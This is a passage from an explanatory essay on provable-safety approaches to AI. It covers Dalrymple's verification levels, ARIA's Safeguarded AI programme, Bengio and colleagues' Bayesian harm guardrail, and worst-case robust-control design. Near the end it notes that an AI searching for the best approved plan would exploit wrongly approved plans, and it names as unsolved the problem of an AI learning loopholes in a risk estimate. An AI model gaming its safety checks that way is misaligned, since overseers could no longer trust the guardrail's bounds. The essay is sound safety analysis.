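Dalrymple describes V7 as an adversarial search for the worst resolution of the nondeterministic variables. Such a search returns the worst resolution it has found. If it calculates each probability exactly, the probability of harm it returns cannot exceed the true worst case, but may be far below it.

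Suppose a model has 20 unresolved yes-or-no choices, which gives about a million deterministic resolutions. Harm has probability 0.3 under one of them and 0.01 under all the others. A search that tries 10,000 at random has about a 1 per cent chance of finding the bad one. Otherwise it reports 0.01, and the system appears to meet a cap of 0.05 that it actually exceeds. A search that starts in the right region may do much better, but the reported figure doesn't reveal whether it did. Finding one bad resolution is enough to show that a system exceeds the cap, but a search must cover every resolution to show that it doesn't.

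A V9 certificate approaches the worst case from above. One common kind is a function B that gives each state of the model a number of at least 0. It must satisfy two conditions:

- B is at least 1 in every harmful state;
- the expected value of B at the next step never exceeds its present value, whatever the unresolved choices.

It follows that

worst-case P(harm ever occurs) ≤ B(starting state).

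To see why, suppose we stop the process as soon as harm occurs. The expected value of B can't have risen above its starting value. But B is at least 1 whenever harm has occurred, so its expected value is at least the probability of harm.

A certificate of this kind gave the upper bound of 0.022 for the small machine used to introduce the FireWire calculation, with B equal to 0.022 when the machine is running and 0.218 when it is degraded. A search that tried only the resolutions with choice A would have given 0.01, less than half the true worst case.

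A certificate's upper bound can also be higher than the true worst-case probability. If the bound is 0.06 and the cap is 0.05, the system may still meet the cap, but showing this requires a tighter certificate. Running a search as well helps, because the true worst case lies between the highest probability the search finds and the certificate's bound.

V8 differs from V9 because a measure of coverage doesn't bound the worst case by itself. If a search has covered 99 per cent of the possible inputs, the worst one may be in the remaining 1 per cent, and an adversary would choose it. Getting a bound from coverage requires more information, such as a distribution over the inputs or a limit on how much the probability of harm can differ between neighbouring inputs. If that probability differs by at most 0.02 between any untested input and the nearest tested one, adding 0.02 to the highest probability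 the search found gives a sound bound.

Dalrymple and colleagues say that strong guarantees need at least V8. ARIA at first asked for sound bounds, then revised its plan to accept V7 as well. It was therefore willing to fund V7 methods, whose figures might be too low at any given moment.

### Changes to the programme

According to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025), the programme had £59 million, and nine teams were to work on applications. Nobuko Yoshida and Dave Parker led a project to verify AI systems that manage business processes. The project used PRISM, the software that produced the FireWire figures. Another team was to coordinate electric cars, heat pumps and batteries on the British power grid. Its researchers said that the industry had not adopted the learning method they wanted to use because the method lacked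 safety guarantees.

In November 2025 ARIA stopped choosing a team for the machine learning part of the programme. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that AI models had improved faster than he expected. He thought many of the abilities the team was meant to develop would soon arrive anyway, and that he would probably have selected nobody. He proposed a verified firewall as a first demonstration. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, Dalrymple later became an adviser.

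Nora Ammann now directs the programme. In its revised thesis of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, she reports moving £18 million from machine learning to tools for modelling and proof. She also considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before, and puts cybersecurity first. When the thesis appeared, the tools were fully funded, but certified AI control of critical systems was still an aim. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

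The new focus suits verification because much of software security needs no probabilities. A firewall has to block forbidden traffic whatever an attacker sends. If the proof that it does so is correct and the proof's assumptions hold, its worst-case probability of failure is 0. Ammann still wants the tools to handle random and unresolved variables together and to support caps on the probability of harm.

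### Bengio's guardrail

A guardrail checks each action that an AI system proposes and refuses those whose estimated probability of harm exceeds a threshold. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) describes a guardrail based on a set of hypotheses about the world. Each hypothesis assigns a probability to the data observed so far and to harm from the proposed action. Bayes' rule gives each hypothesis a weight, which is its probability given the data.

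Averaging the hypotheses' harm probabilities could hide a correct warning from a hypothesis with little weight. Taking the highest harm probability over every hypothesis would let any far-fetched one block an action. Bengio and colleagues look for hypotheses that are cautious but still plausible. They rank the hypotheses by weight, so that w₁ ≥ w₂ ≥ w₃ and so on, and keep the nth one if

wₙ ≥ α(w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ),

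where α is a cut-off between 0 and 1. They then prove that

true P(harm) ≤ highest P(harm) among the hypotheses kept.

If α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true hypothesis, then with probability at least 1 − δ, this holds at every step and for every proposed action.

The proof resembles the argument for the certificate. If the data come from the true hypothesis, 1 divided by its weight never rises in expectation, so the chance that it ever reaches 1/δ times its starting value is at most δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, then, the true hypothesis always keeps a weight of at least δ times its prior probability. That is more than α, and since all the weights add up to 1, the true hypothesis passes the cut-off.

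The theorem doesn't require the data to be independent, which matters because an AI system's actions affect the data it receives next. It assumes that the true hypothesis is on a finite or countable list and has a prior probability above 0. It also assumes exact weights, but a practical guardrail would have to estimate them, probably with a neural network.

For independent data from a fixed distribution, Bengio and colleagues use a simpler rule: pick the hypothesis with the largest product of weight and harm probability. After enough data, the harm probability under that hypothesis is at least the true one, but the theorem doesn't establish how much data is needed.

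### Where to put the cut-off

Suppose three hypotheses remain:

| Hypothesis | Weight | Probability of harm | Kept if α is at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| first | 0.70 | 0.001 | 1 |
| second | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| third | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.05 |

The average probability of harm is 0.7 × 0.001 + 0.25 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.6, or about 0.033. The worst case over all three hypotheses is 0.6. If α is 0.1, the guardrail drops the third hypothesis and its worst-case estimate falls to 0.01, which is below the average. With a threshold of 0.02, the guardrail would then allow an action that would be rejected using the average, even though the guardrail is meant to be cautious. This happens because the cut-off excludes the third hypothesis, which has a weight of only 0.05 but contributes about nine-tenths of the average risk.

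The theorem gives only a weak guarantee for that choice of α. If each hypothesis started with a prior probability of 1/3, a cut-off of 0.1 requires δ to be above 0.3, so the bound might fail with probability 0.3. For 95 per cent confidence, α must be below 0.017, and the guardrail then keeps the third hypothesis and reports 0.6. The simpler rule also selects the third hypothesis, because 0.05 × 0.6 is the largest of the three products.

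### An exploding slot machine

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Each arm has a known list of ten zeros and ones, and a hidden list of the same length determines the rewards. An arm's average reward is the number of places where both lists have a 1, and each reward also includes random noise. If a reward exceeds a fixed limit, the machine explodes and the episode ends, so the arms with the highest average rewards are also the most likely to cause an explosion.

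Bengio and colleagues ran 10,000 episodes of at most 25 steps for each setting. They compared their two guardrails with one that averages over the hypotheses and one that is given the true probability of harm.

The guardrail refused almost every action when α was close to 0, so there were few explosions and little reward. When α was close to 1, it refused few actions and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it performed much like averaging, and sometimes had both more explosions and less reward than averaging did. The three hypotheses above show how that can happen.

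The theorem covers only the very cautious end of this range. The 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible hidden lists are all equally likely at the start, so 95 per cent confidence requires α to be below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005. Once α exceeds about 0.001, the theorem gives no guarantee.

In practice, the estimate was at least as high as the true probability of harm much more often than the theorem guarantees. This overall result came from less dangerous actions, where an underestimate would have mattered less. For actions with a true harm probability of 0.5, the estimate was usually too low when α was large.

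Even the cheating guardrail allowed many explosions at a threshold of 0.1. Bengio and colleagues note that 25 actions, each with a 0.1 chance of harm, would cause an explosion with probability 0.93. Keeping the risk for the whole episode to 1 per cent would require each action's risk to be about 0.0004 or less. A cap on the risk of single actions therefore gives little assurance about an AI system that takes thousands of them.

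### Hypotheses that leave something open

Bengio's theorem requires the exact truth to be on the list of hypotheses, which is a strong requirement when the world is more complicated than any hypothesis a computer can handle. Infra-Bayesian theory, a line of AI safety research by Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, relaxes this requirement by letting each hypothesis be a set of distributions. For example, the hypothesis "the part fails with probability between 0.1 and 0.3 each day" can be true even if the switch follows a rule too complicated to write down.

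Under the theory, the best policy for one such hypothesis is the one with the lowest worst-case expected loss, as in Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule. If there are several hypotheses, a person can assign ordinary probabilities to them. For example, if a policy has a worst-case expected loss of 0.3 under a hypothesis with probability 0.9, and 0.6 under another with probability 0.1, its score is 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.33. The theory also covers when a policy can learn which hypothesis holds, judged by comparing its loss with that of the best policy for someone who already knew the right hypothesis. The truth still has to lie in at least one of the sets, but it is easier to choose a set that contains the truth than to choose the one correct distribution.

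### When the truth is outside the set

The main objection to all these methods is that a bound doesn't account for possibilities the model leaves out. Chen, Aravena and Zhou (2007) argue in *Risk Analysis in Robust Control* that designing for the worst case can even make a system more dangerous. They study controllers, devices that keep a machine steady.

The example machine has two uncertain properties. The number p is how fast a disturbance grows by itself, and a negative p means that the disturbance dies away. The number q is how strongly the machine responds to the controller. p is normally distributed with mean −10 and standard deviation 10, and q is normally distributed with mean 20 and standard deviation 5. Controller A keeps the machine stable if p is below both 10 and 3q. Controller B keeps it stable if p is below 2q.

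A worst-case designer allows each number to be up to 17 away from its mean, so the worst combination is p = 7 and q = 3. The designer picks controller A, which handles this combination because 7 is below both 10 and 9, over controller B, which fails because 7 is above 6. But A fails whenever p reaches 10, just outside the allowed range, and this alone has probability 0.023. B fails with probability about 0.0002. A is therefore 112 times as likely to fail as B, and in a second, similar example the ratio is about 22,000.

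The designer rejected B because of a corner that makes up 0.02 per cent of the allowed range. Choosing A instead sacrificed safety in a much more probable region that the designer had declared impossible.

One reply is that this designer used the wrong worst case. In the example p and q have known distributions, so they should not be treated as chosen by an adversary, and B has the lower worst-case probability of failure. If the designer still uses the range, the guarantee must include the probability that p and q fall outside it. That probability is 0.09, so the justified bound for A is 0.09 rather than 0.

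The example also depends on the size of the range. Both controllers would pass if the allowed distance from the mean were below about 16.7, and both would fail if it were above 17.5. But a designer who prefers whichever controller tolerates the larger range would still choose A. The objection also remains when nobody knows the distributions, because the designer then can't calculate the probability of leaving the range.

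Dalrymple and colleagues offer three answers to the worry that a world model may be wrong. The first is to include the chance of error in the safety bound. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, and errors at different steps are independent, then a proof of safety within the model means the real system is safe with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Over 3,600 steps, this bound is 0.996 if ε is one in a million, but only 0.027 if ε is one in a thousand.

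A fixed ε may also be too optimistic for a system that searches among many plans. Suppose one in every thousand plans the model approves is approved wrongly. A plan picked at random from the approved ones would be a mistake with probability 0.001. But if the bad plan has the highest predicted reward, an AI system that looks for the best approved plan will choose it every time. Bengio and colleagues list as unsolved the related problem of making sure that an AI system hasn't learned to find loopholes in the risk estimate.

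The second answer is that an AI system can be seriously dangerous only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, which would show that sufficiently accurate models are possible. This is less convincing because a verifier has to cover every harmful side effect, not just predict whether the system's plan will work. People may also be unable to audit a good model inside a neural network.

The third answer is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. People can then check the assumptions, though they may still be false. Dalrymple proposes monitoring a system while it runs and switching to a more cautious backup when observations stop fitting the model. In the controller example, a monitor that could measure p would raise the alarm at 7, before controller A fails at 10. The monitor wouldn't help if p jumped from 5 to 12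 in one step.

### When the set is too wide

Adding possibilities to the model protects against omissions, but it can make the bound useless. Suppose a robot carries hot drinks, and the model allows the person at home to do anything physically possible, including jumping into the robot at the last moment. The worst-case probability of a burn is then close to 1 for almost any plan that moves a cup. Suppose instead that the person steps into the robot's path on at most one trip in 100, and that the robot then fails to stop at most one time in 1,000, whatever the person does. The bound falls to one in 100,000 per trip, but it now depends on the figure of one in 100, a claim about people that somebody has to justify.

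Sometimes the probability of harm exceeds the cap even if the AI does nothing. If a storm could injure people with probability 0.02 whatever a power grid's controller does, no controller can meet a cap of 0.01 on all injuries. Dalrymple suggests counting only harm to people who would have been unharmed if the AI had done nothing. If the controller causes no extra injuries in a storm and injures somebody with probability 0.001 in calm weather, its worst-case probability of harm is then 0.001. Counting harm this way requires the model to predict what would have happened without the AI, which is harder to check than what did happen.

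Bengio and colleagues have no limit on how far their guardrail's estimate can exceed the true risk. Some simple hypotheses may fit any amount of data and still predict harm from harmless actions, and an AI system that refuses those actions never collects the evidence against those hypotheses. One remedy they mention is a human mentor who demonstrates safe behaviour, so that the mentor's actions provide the evidence.
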